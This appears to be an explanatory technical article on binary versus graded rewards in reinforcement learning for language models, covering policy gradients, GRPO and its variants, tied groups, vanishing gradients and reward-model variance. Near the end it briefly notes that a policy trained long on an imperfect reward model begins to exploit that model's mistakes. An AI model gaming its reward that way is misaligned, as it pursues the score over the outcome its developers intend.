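# Graded and binary rewards in reinforcement learning

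## What a learner takes from a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries a task many times, receives a number called a reward after each try, and changes so that tries with high rewards become more common. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, large language models. A binary reward has two values, usually 1 for full success and 0 for everything else. A graded reward has several values or a continuous range, and should rise as the tries get better. For example, a program that passes seven of its ten tests might earn 0.7. The choice of reward determines which tries the training treats alike, and therefore how much the system can learn from tries that don't fully succeed.

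The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action or answer in a situation. In current systems it is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. An attempt is one complete try at a task sampled from the policy, such as a robot's run at opening a door or a language model's whole answer to a maths question. Papers also call it a rollout, trajectory, response or completion. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a training service that the company is now winding down, describes a cycle in which the service samples several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

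### The policy-gradient rule

Most algorithms that perform this update on language models are policy-gradient methods. They find the direction in which the parameters must move to make an attempt more probable, then multiply that direction by a number that expresses how good the attempt was. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a positive number makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative number makes it less likely.

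"How good" needs a point of comparison, and the baseline supplies it. A baseline is a reference level of reward, for example the average reward of comparable attempts. The reward minus the baseline is the attempt's advantage. In symbols the rule is:

update = average over attempts of (R − b) × ∇ log π(attempt)

Here R is the attempt's reward, b is the baseline, and π(attempt) is the probability that the policy assigns to the attempt. The gradient ∇ log π(attempt) points in the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest.

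The rule follows from the goal of raising the expected reward, which is the sum, over all possible attempts, of each attempt's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π(attempt) × R over all attempts. Listing every attempt is impossible, but ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average weighted by probability, which the learner can estimate from a sample of attempts. For a robot, the probability of an attempt also depends on physics, but the physics terms don't contain the policy's parameters and drop out of the gradient, so the method needs no model of the environment.

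The feature of the derivation that matters most for choosing between binary and graded rewards is that the reward enters only as a number. The method never differentiates through the grader, so any information the grader has about an attempt but leaves out of that number has no effect on the update.

The baseline b does not change the average update, provided it does not depend on the attempt being judged. Baselines go back at least to REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm. The baseline's contribution to the average update is b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out this proof for language models, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The baseline does affect the noise in the updates. Without one, a sample in which all rewards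 are positive pushes the probability of every sampled attempt upwards, and it takes many samples before the better attempts pull ahead.

### Why only differences count

Since any constant baseline leaves the average update alone, so does any constant added to every reward. Rewards of 0 and 1 teach the same thing as rewards of 100 and 101. With the average of a group of G attempts as the baseline, a little algebra makes the point more directly:

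R₁ − mean = [(R₁ − R₁) + (R₁ − R₂) + … + (R₁ − R_G)] / G

An attempt's advantage is the average difference between its reward and the rewards of all attempts in the group, including itself. Two attempts with the same reward therefore add nothing to each other's advantage, even if one was a near miss and the other was nonsense. If every attempt gets the same reward, high or low, every advantage is zero, and the rewards don't make any attempt more or less likely to be repeated.

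When rewards arrive at every step, adding a constant to each one changes the total more for longer attempts, because they collect it more often. Giving a robot an extra 0.1 per second therefore changes what it learns, while an extra 0.1 per run does not.

OpenAI tells users to evaluate their model before training and to go ahead only if its scores fall between the grader's minimum and maximum. A model whose scores are all at the minimum or all at the maximum gives training no differences to learn from.

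### The group as a yardstick

Where the baseline comes from is a matter of engineering. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its prediction. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, as a way to do without it. GRPO samples several attempts at the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. In the original experiments the group had 64 answers. The method then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average:

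advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose eight answers to one question are scored with a binary reward. If two are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. The sample standard deviation divides by seven and would give +1.62 and −0.54 in the first case. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of divisor among the things that affect the estimate. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero. Programmers add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage in the group comes out as zero.

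Subtracting the mean removes the reward's level, and dividing by the standard deviation removes its scale. If success earns 10 instead of 1 and failure still earns 0, the gaps and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the advantages stay the same, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator. Under GRPO, the two values of a binary reward therefore don't matter, as long as success gets the higher one. The relative spacing of a graded reward's scores does matter, so scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce different advantages from scores of 0, 0.9 and 1.

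Several close relatives of GRPO leave out the division, as does plain REINFORCE with a baseline. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Liu and colleagues proposed, uses only the reward minus the group mean. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that RLOO's result is Dr. GRPO's multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of attempts in the group. For a group of eight, this factor is 8/7. Because it is constant, adjusting the learning rate (the size of the training steps) can offset it.

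Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, where nearly all rewards are the same and the standard deviation is small. Bay and Yearick calculated the size of this effect for binary rewards. For a given contrast between right and wrong answers, the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, it is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. A group with one right answer in eight therefore produces an update 66% as large as that of an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO.

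The evidence that this extra weight does harm is less conclusive than the name "Done Right" suggests. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports shorter wrong answers with Dr. GRPO, but the variant also removes a division by answer length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested division by the standard deviation separately and found that it generally made final performance worse, but only on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, and one task is not enough to settle the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that without the division, a hard question with a single correct answer counts for less, and such questions may be the ones most worth learning from. The issue is secondary for comparing binary and graded rewards, because dividing a whole group by one positive number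 never changes the sign of an advantage and never separates two attempts with equal rewards.

### Graded does not mean dense

A reward has two properties that the literature often runs together. One is the number of values it can take, which makes it binary or graded. The other is how often it arrives. It may come once, at the end of the attempt, or at many steps along the way, in which case it is dense. The four combinations all exist:

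| | Once, at the end | At many steps (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| **Binary** | A check of the final answer, right or wrong | A mark of right or wrong for each step of the reasoning |
| **Graded** | The share of tests that a program passes | The change, at each stage, in the estimated probability of a correct final answer |

The security questionnaire in OpenAI's guide uses a reward that is graded but not dense, because the whole answer gets a single score at the end. The model must say whether a company policy covers a question and explain why. An exact check of the verdict counts for half of the score. A second language model grades the explanation at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and this grade counts for the other half. If the second model keeps to these five grades, the total has nine possible values. A graded reward like this produces fewer ties than a binary one, but it still produces some.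 For example, a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation and a right verdict with a worthless explanation both earn 0.5.

Process reward models, by contrast, often give feedback that is dense but barely graded. These networks score each step of a chain of reasoning, and people often train them on labels with only two values, correct and incorrect, or three if "neutral" is allowed. Adding up the step scores can make the feedback graded. If each correct step earns 1 and each incorrect step 0, an attempt with three correct steps out of five totals 3, and the totals of different attempts form a scale.

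The word "sparse" causes much of the confusion. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, uses it for rewards that arrive only at the end of a generation. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a binary reward that hardly any attempt earns, and calls the share of passed tests "denser", although both rewards are a single score for a finished program. "Granularity" can be just as confusing. It seems to refer to how fine the scale is, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it to distinguish rewards for outcomes from rewards for steps.

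Density helps assign credit within an attempt, while grading helps rank attempts against each other. With one reward at the end, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so the good and bad parts of that answer become more or less likely together. With a reward for each step, *DeepSeekMath* sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it, so some tokens in an answer can become more likely while others become less likely. A designer may want only one of these properties, but some techniques provide both. For example, potential-based shaping adds a reward based on each change in a chosen score of the situation and leaves the best policy unchanged.

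### An example with three behaviours

A made-up example shows how grading changes the advantages. Suppose a policy attempts a two-stage task and behaves in one of three ways. With probability 0.89 it fails the first stage, with probability 0.10 it gets halfway, finishing the first stage but failing the second, and with probability 0.01 it solves the task. The policy receives a single reward at the end, and the baseline is its average reward.

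The binary reward pays 0, 0 and 1. Its average is 0.01. The graded reward pays 0, 0.5 and 1, and its average is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.06. Subtracting these averages gives the advantages:

| Behaviour | Probability | Binary reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0.89 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Halfway | 0.10 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.5 | +0.44 |
| Solved | 0.01 | 1 | +0.99 | 1 | +0.94 |

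Under the binary reward, the update makes attempts that finish only the first stage slightly less likely, just as it does attempts that achieve nothing. It reinforces only the one attempt in a hundred that solves the task. Under the graded reward, attempts that finish only the first stage have a large positive advantage. They are ten times as common as solved attempts, so a modest sample will usually contain some.

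Standardising advantages as GRPO does still leaves stuck and halfway tied under the binary reward. Dividing by the standard deviation over the whole policy gives advantages of −0.10, −0.10 and +9.95 for the binary reward, and −0.34, +2.48 and +5.30 for the graded one. The advantages are larger than before, but the grader gave stuck and halfway the same binary score, and no later arithmetic can recover the difference.

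The designer chose the value 0.5, judging that finishing the first stage is worth half a success. The update uses this value whether or not finishing the first stage tends to lead to a solution. If an attempt finishes the first stage in a way that makes the second impossible, it still gets an advantage of +0.44 and is reinforced as strongly as any other attempt that finishes only the first stage.

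## When every attempt gets the same score

A group is tied (papers often call it degenerate) when all its attempts receive the same reward. Its advantages are then all zero, so the model learns nothing from it. An occasional tie only wastes the computing time spent on sampling, but if most groups tie, training can nearly stop.

### How often groups tie

Suppose the reward is binary and each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All G attempts in a group succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Adding the two gives:

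chance of a tied group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success probability p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 | under 0.01 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so ties are common both when a task is far too hard for the policy and when the policy has mastered it. An all-correct group is usually a minor loss, because the policy has little left to learn from the task. All-wrong groups are the more serious problem. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that the questions that would most extend a model's abilities often give it no signal. They also note that for a hard task the chance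 of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is roughly G × p. A task with a 1% success rate needs groups of about 69 attempts before a mixed group becomes as likely as a tied one.

A graded reward makes ties rarer because attempts that would tie under a binary reward can get different scores. In the earlier example with three behaviours, 92% of groups of eight would tie under the binary reward. With half a point for getting halfway, the figure is 0.89^8 + 0.10^8 + 0.01^8, or 39%. A group in which every attempt gets stuck still ties under the graded reward, because every attempt scores zero.

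A group with tied scores can still change the network. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from a reference copy of the model, whether or not the rewards differ. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect with 190 competition maths problems that a small model had either always solved or never solved in 512 tries. When GRPO trained on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. In an ordinary run, the policy also learns from other tasks. Because all tasks share one network, that learning can help the policy sometimes succeed at a task it had always failed.

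### Why averages underestimate ties

The formula describes a single task. Applying it to the average success rate of a whole training set underestimates the share of groups that tie. Suppose the policy always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. The average success rate is 0.5, so the formula gives a tie rate of one half for groups of two, but every group ties.

The same thing happens, less drastically, whenever tasks differ in difficulty. The chance of a tie is a U-shaped function of the success rate p, so by Jensen's inequality its average over many tasks is never below its value at the average p. For groups of two, the chance of a tie is p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p + 2p², so the true tie rate exceeds the rate predicted from the average p by exactly twice the variance of p across tasks.

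Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured this for Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. At the start of a run with groups of two, 57.5% of the problems had an estimated success rate of 0 and 22.5% had a rate of 1. The average success rate was 0.325, for which the formula predicts a tie rate of 56%. Working problem by problem, they put the tie rate at 90%. They seem to have calculated this figure rather than counted tied groups, because the formula gives exactly 90% if the model solves the other 20% of the problems half the time. If they estimated each problem's success rate from only one pair of answers, 80% of the pairs actually tied, which is still far above 56%.

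The software logged 800 groups of four attempts in one training run of 200 steps. Every attempt was wrong in 54.75% of the groups and right in 14.5%, so 69% were tied, compared with the 32% predicted from the model's average accuracy of about 0.25. That left the model 246 mixed groups to learn from over the whole run. Each step used four groups on average, so a typical step had one mixed group.

### Replacing the group mean with a fixed reference

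Nie and colleagues then tested whether the ties were holding the model back. They replaced the group mean with a constant baseline of one half and doubled the result, which gives an advantage of 2r − 1, where r is the binary reward. A right answer gets +1 and a wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group, so even a tied group produces an update.

The comparison method, which the paper calls "DrGRPO", keeps the division by the standard deviation and so is closer to ordinary GRPO than to Dr. GRPO. The researchers trained with each method for 200 steps, then scored the resulting models on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. Before this training, the model scored 25.5%.

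| Advantage | Groups of 4: mean accuracy (range) | Groups of 8: mean accuracy (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 28.4% (26.5–30.6), 7 runs | 81.7% (80.9–82.2), 7 runs |
| Fixed reference | 73.8% (64.6–90.1), 7 runs | 85.8% (82.6–93.6), 5 runs |

With groups of four, training with the group mean as the reference achieved almost nothing, and the worst run with a fixed reference beat the best run without one by 34 points. The logs of one pair of runs fit the explanation. The share of all-wrong groups fell from 0.70 to 0.10 with the fixed reference, while the share of groups whose attempts all got the same score stayed near 0.7 with the group mean.

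Another variant makes it less likely that the fixed reference won simply because its updates were larger. This variant also uses a fixed threshold but gives each answer in an all-wrong group of four only −1/4. For a task with a success rate of 0.25, its average update is smaller than the group-mean method's (1.02 versus 1.43 on a common scale), but it still reached 45.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that whether tied groups contribute at all matters more than the average size of the update.

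The runs with groups of eight show that a group mean can work with binary rewards. Larger groups tie less often, and the gap between the methods shrank from 45 points to 4. Ties are therefore much more of a concern when the computing budget only allows small groups. Group size does not explain the whole improvement, however, because the runs with larger groups also accumulated gradients over eight batches per update instead of four and cut answers off at 192 tokens instead of 256.

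The headline gap depends heavily on how the model is tested. In a separate test on 200 questions, with answers sampled at random and up to 512 tokens allowed, the untrained model got 81.4% right, the group-mean model 85.3% and the fixed-reference model 93.2%. The untrained model got only about one in four right under greedy decoding, so it probably knew the arithmetic already. Training may have partly taught it to finish within the limit or to present the answer in the form the grader required. If most wrong answers shared a fault of that kind, making all of them less likely would have been unusually effective.

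Results with a fixed reference also vary a lot between runs, and nearly all the evidence comes from one model and one dataset. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, three runs with groups of eight averaged 29.3% with the fixed reference and 32.3% with the group mean. The three fixed-reference runs scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, so the average doesn't represent any of them well. Qwen3.5-2B, a much weaker model, did not improve on GSM8K.

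### What happens in an all-wrong group

In an all-wrong group, a fixed reference gives every sampled answer −1, so it lowers them all without ranking them.

Penalizing every answer in an all-wrong group can still help on average. The answers are random draws from the policy's wrong answers, so making them less likely tends to reduce the total probability of being wrong and raise p, the probability of being right. Nie and colleagues prove that the average contribution of all-wrong groups is (1 − p)^(G−1) × ∇p, a step in the direction that increases p. Most policies use a softmax to turn a network's scores into probabilities, and for these ∇p shrinks towards zero as p does. The average contribution is then close to zero when p is very small, which may be why the weakest model did not benefit.

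The effect of a single group can differ greatly from this average. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer A with probability 0.6, another wrong answer B with probability 0.3 and the right answer C with probability 0.1, and each answer has its own adjustable score. The model samples four answers and all are A. A small update lowers the probability of A, and 85% of what A loses goes to B and 15% to C, because B was already more probable than C. Over many all-wrong groups, B is sampled and pushed down too, so once much of the noise has cancelled out, C receives on average 88% of what A loses.

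Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, describe the same redistribution in language models, where the probability taken from wrong answers moves to other plausible answers according to the probabilities the model already gave them. They found that penalising wrong answers without reinforcing right ones improved maths performance and often matched GRPO. So a model with a good prior can learn from penalties alone. However, their result covers wrong answers in general, not specifically groups in which every attempt failed.

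Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence against a fixed reference in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained with plain REINFORCE, using rewards of +1 and −1 and four answers per question, which gives the same advantages as Nie and colleagues' fixed reference. Averaged over three maths benchmarks, its accuracy was 53.9% against GRPO's 56.3% for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 24.2% against 28.4% for a smaller Llama model. When they filtered the Llama model's training data, removing the all-wrong groups brought the largest gain, while removing the all-correct ones did little. They conclude that GRPO works well largely because it ignores all-wrong groups. However, subtracting the group mean also gives those groups zero advantage, and it brought no gain by itself in their experiments, which fits this explanation poorly.

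Batch size may explain much of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues sampled 1,024 questions per iteration. Even if 70% of the groups had tied, about 300 mixed groups would have remained. That is enough to estimate the gradient reasonably well without the noise from all-wrong groups. Nie and colleagues had about one mixed group per step.

The mathematics also supports this. If the method subtracts the group mean and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average update for a task is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, however often its groups tie. With groups of four this is 75%, even for a task whose groups tie 96% of the time, because the rare mixed groups make up for the tied ones. Ties therefore make learning slow and erratic in small batches. In large batches, which always contain some mixed groups, ties mainly waste the computing time spent on the tied groups. This remains a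 conjecture, because no experiment has yet compared the two methods across a range of batch sizes with everything else held fixed.

### When ties are not the explanation

When training with a binary reward stalls, ties may not be the cause. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong correlation, −0.86, between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and a model's performance at different points in training. But a weaker model fails every attempt on more problems anyway, so the correlation would appear even if ties did no harm.

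*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) looks at individual problems. With groups of eight attempts, problems on which a model improved slowly produced a mixed group on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for problems it learned normally and 5.26 for easy ones. Slow problems therefore got fewer usable updates. But each of the 156 slow problems had a mixed group in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them had at least as many as the average for normally learned problems, so something else slowed learning on those 35. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't shrink their updates either, since on steps with mixed groups it scaled hard problems up by about 17% more than easy ones.

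Ties are also an unlikely explanation for a training stall that *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) attributes to vanishing advantages. The model was being trained to check claims against source documents, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and it made no progress in 350 steps. Its success rate at the start was about 0.37. At that rate, only 2.5% of groups of eight would tie if all the claims were equally difficult. Uneven difficulty could raise that figure, but *SEVA* describes the typical group as having five to seven zeros out of eight. Such a group is mixed, so GRPO gives its right answers large positive advantages. The case suggests that a binary reward can fail for reasons other than ties, such as rewarding a correct verdict reached by a lucky guess.

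### Long tasks that pay only at the end

Ties become almost certain when a task requires many correct choices in a row and gives a reward only if all of them are correct. If there are 20 choices with two options each, a policy that chooses at random gets all 20 right once in 2^20 attempts, or about once in a million. With groups of 64 attempts, only one group in roughly 16,000 would contain a success.

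The policy can become much better at the individual choices before this changes:

| Chance of getting each choice right | Chance of completing all 20 | Tied groups at G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | over 99.99% |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 99.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.012 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 3% |

Raising the chance of getting each choice right from 0.5 to 0.7 makes success about 800 times as likely, but nearly every group of eight attempts still gets the same score. A graded reward that counted correct choices would easily distinguish these policies.

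Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an even harsher version, adapted from earlier work by Sebastian Thrun. An agent moves along a chain of n states towards a goal at the far end. One of its three actions moves it forward and the other two move it back. If it chooses actions at random, it takes an expected 3(2^n − n − 1) steps to reach the goal, or about 10^15 for a chain of 50 states. Until it gets there, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. Kakade and Langford observe that this estimate is quite accurate about the gradient's size, which is tiny, but doesn't give the direction the learner needs.

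Measuring the gradient more accurately would not solve the problem, because the gradient itself is tiny. In the 20-choice task, the probability of success is the product of the 20 individual probabilities, so its slope with respect to any one of them is the product of the other 19. If each is 0.5, that slope is about two in a million. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a general version for a chain with four actions per state. If the correct action has a probability below 1/4 in every state, then for sufficiently long chains of length H, even the exact gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4). Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape a plateau would not help either. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a similar chain to show that, without varied starting states, a poor policy can be a true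 local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it.

Rewarding the agent at intermediate steps does not always remove the difficulty. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain-like task with carefully chosen immediate rewards. In this task, the policy becomes less likely to make the correct later choices until it has nearly mastered the earlier ones, and the time needed to learn each later choice grows at least geometrically.

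These results apply to one family of methods with unfavourable starting points. A pretrained language model seldom chooses at random, and it may begin near the bottom of the table above, where mixed groups are common. The chain is also not inherently difficult to solve. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that exploration algorithms, which steer an agent towards rarely visited states, solve it with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. Kakade and Langford's remedy was to start attempts from many different states, including some close to the goal. If an agent starts with 19 of the 20 choices already made correctly, a random policy gets the last one right half the time.

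## When scores barely differ

The spread of scores among a policy's likely attempts can matter more than the number of values the reward can take. A reward with a thousand possible values seldom produces an exact tie, but a policy can still learn very little from it if the scores are close together. Suppose a grader uses a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and the scores of a policy's likely answers are uniformly distributed between 0.70 and 0.73. Their standard deviation is below 0.009. A binary reward that only one attempt in a hundred earns has a standard deviation of almost 0.1, more than eleven times as large.

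### How the gradient depends on the spread

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an upper limit on what a policy can learn from one input, such as a single question, in one step:

size of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the standard deviation is taken over the rewards of the current policy's answers to this input. L is the length of the answer in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the network's raw scores for the next token respond to a change in its parameters. As the standard deviation goes to zero, so does the gradient, whatever the average reward is. An input whose likely answers all earn about 0.3 changes the policy as little as one whose likely answers all earn 0.99.

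A short argument from the policy-gradient rule shows why. With the policy's average reward as the baseline b, the gradient is the average of (R − b) × ∇ log π. The softmax at the network's output keeps ∇ log π for a whole answer below √2 × L × γ. The gradient therefore can't exceed that limit times the average distance between R and b, which is never larger than the standard deviation of R. The resulting limit on the gradient is proportional to the standard deviation itself, which makes it stricter than the published one.

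Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the update for a whole batch rather than for each input, so an input with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others in its batch.

To find out how common such inputs are, Razin and colleagues trained two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on the seven text-generation datasets in the GRUE benchmark. Three of the datasets contained many inputs whose rewards had a low average and almost no spread. Before this training, the models often responded to these inputs by continuing the text instead of doing the task, and these continuations all earned about the same low score. In NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the correlation between an input's initial reward standard deviation and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 under supervised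 fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy reference answers.

Poor sampling could have produced the same pattern, because a policy that never finds a good answer can't learn from it. The researchers therefore built classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to divide its probability among several labels per example, then gave a reward of 1 for one label and −1 for all others. When the rewarded label was not among those the network had first learned for that example, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with exact gradients, while supervised training succeeded quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/(reward standard deviation)² with reinforcement learning, but only with the logarithm of 1/(reward standard deviation)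 with supervised training.

In these classification tasks the reward had only two values, so the spread was small because the right label was rare, not because scores were close together. The theorem covers both situations, but they need different remedies. If correct answers are rare, the policy has to produce them more often. A supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning raised the average training reward on NarrativeQA from 0.10 to 0.54, whereas higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for randomness all lowered it. A warm-up with only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the training steps still led to 96% of the final reward that a full warm-up gave. If the scores of common answers are too close together, the reward itself has to change.

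### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a network called a reward model learns from human preferences to score answers. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't depend on the distance between scores. Squeezing scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 into 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 leaves accuracy unchanged but divides the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 2,500.

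Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved three theorems about the consequences. The first concerns time. To raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, training needs a time that grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy's answers. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, this minimum time rises tenfold. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. The 2023 theorem was not enough to prove this, because a gradient that starts out small might grow quickly. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the parameters can't move far in a short time.

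According to the second theorem, for every starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it rise much faster. The slow model ranks all answers correctly but gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce. The fast model scores a single good answer far above everything else. It can rank the remaining answers wrongly, because pulling the policy towards that one answer is enough to raise the true reward. The time this takes is at most proportional to one over the answer's initial probability, so the policy must already produce it now and then.

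According to the third theorem, which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy. Suppose each model gives a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes gives the first answer but almost never gives the second learns faster from the first model, because the second model's scores are practically constant across its answers. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes gives the second answer but almost never gives the first.

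The last two theorems assume a policy that stores a separate adjustable score for every possible answer, and all three assume exact gradients and very small steps. Real language models meet neither condition, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments. They used an existing high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human judgement and called its scores the true reward. They then trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts for which the training pairs came from the policy's own answers. A sixth had ArmoRM's exact ranking but squeezed scores. After normalising all the rewards to a common scale, they measured how each one separated the answers of a policy with 2.8 billion parameters:

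| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Trained on 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

They trained the policy with each reward for six passes through the prompts, using RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the correlation between a reward's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations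 appear to rest on only six reward models, and one of them was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, which alone lowers the correlation for accuracy.

The head start doesn't last. In longer training with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall, because the policy begins to exploit the model's mistakes. In a second experiment with four publicly available reward models, the best one differed from policy to policy, as the third theorem predicts. The model with the highest variance for every policy had the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark. Training with it produced the largest gain in its own score but not the largest gain in true reward, so variance alone doesn't reliably identify the best reward model.

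### Small compared with what?

Whether a gap of 0.01 between two scores matters depends on its size relative to other quantities in the training run. Its absolute size is arbitrary, since multiplying every reward by 100 turns it into a gap of 1.

Noise in the grader can reverse the ranking of two answers that are close in quality. Suppose the grader adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. The error in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.14. If one answer is really better by 0.05, the grader ranks the pair wrongly 36% of the time. If it is better by 0.5, the grader ranks the pair wrongly about 0.02% of the time.

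Random errors cancel out over many attempts, so they slow learning down without changing its direction. The number of attempts needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to gap, so a gap of 0.05 takes a hundred times as many as a gap of 0.5. Grading each answer repeatedly and averaging the scores also works, but getting the error rate for a gap of 0.05 down to 5% would take 22 gradings per answer. Neither more attempts nor repeated grading removes an error that depends on the answer's content. If a judge adds 0.1 to every long answer, a short answer that is better by 0.05 will still score lower on average.

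The KL penalty for leaving the starting policy is another point of comparison. With this penalty, training maximises the expected reward minus b times the policy's divergence from its starting point. In the ideal end state, each answer's probability is proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward / b)

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis of reward errors on this formula. When two answers' rewards differ by d, the formula implies that training multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(d/b). The last two columns below use b = 0.05 and assume that the policy gives only two answers and that, before training, it gives the better one 10% of the time.

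| True gap | Pairs ranked wrongly | Odds multiplied by | Final share of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 22,000 | 99.96% |

The penalty limits where training ends up, however long it runs. Even with a perfect grader, a gap of 0.01 raises the better answer's share only from 10% to 12%. The strength of this limit depends on the penalty weight, which some developers set much lower. Yuan and colleagues used 0.001 for SEVA, and at that weight the same gap multiplies the better answer's odds by 22,000.

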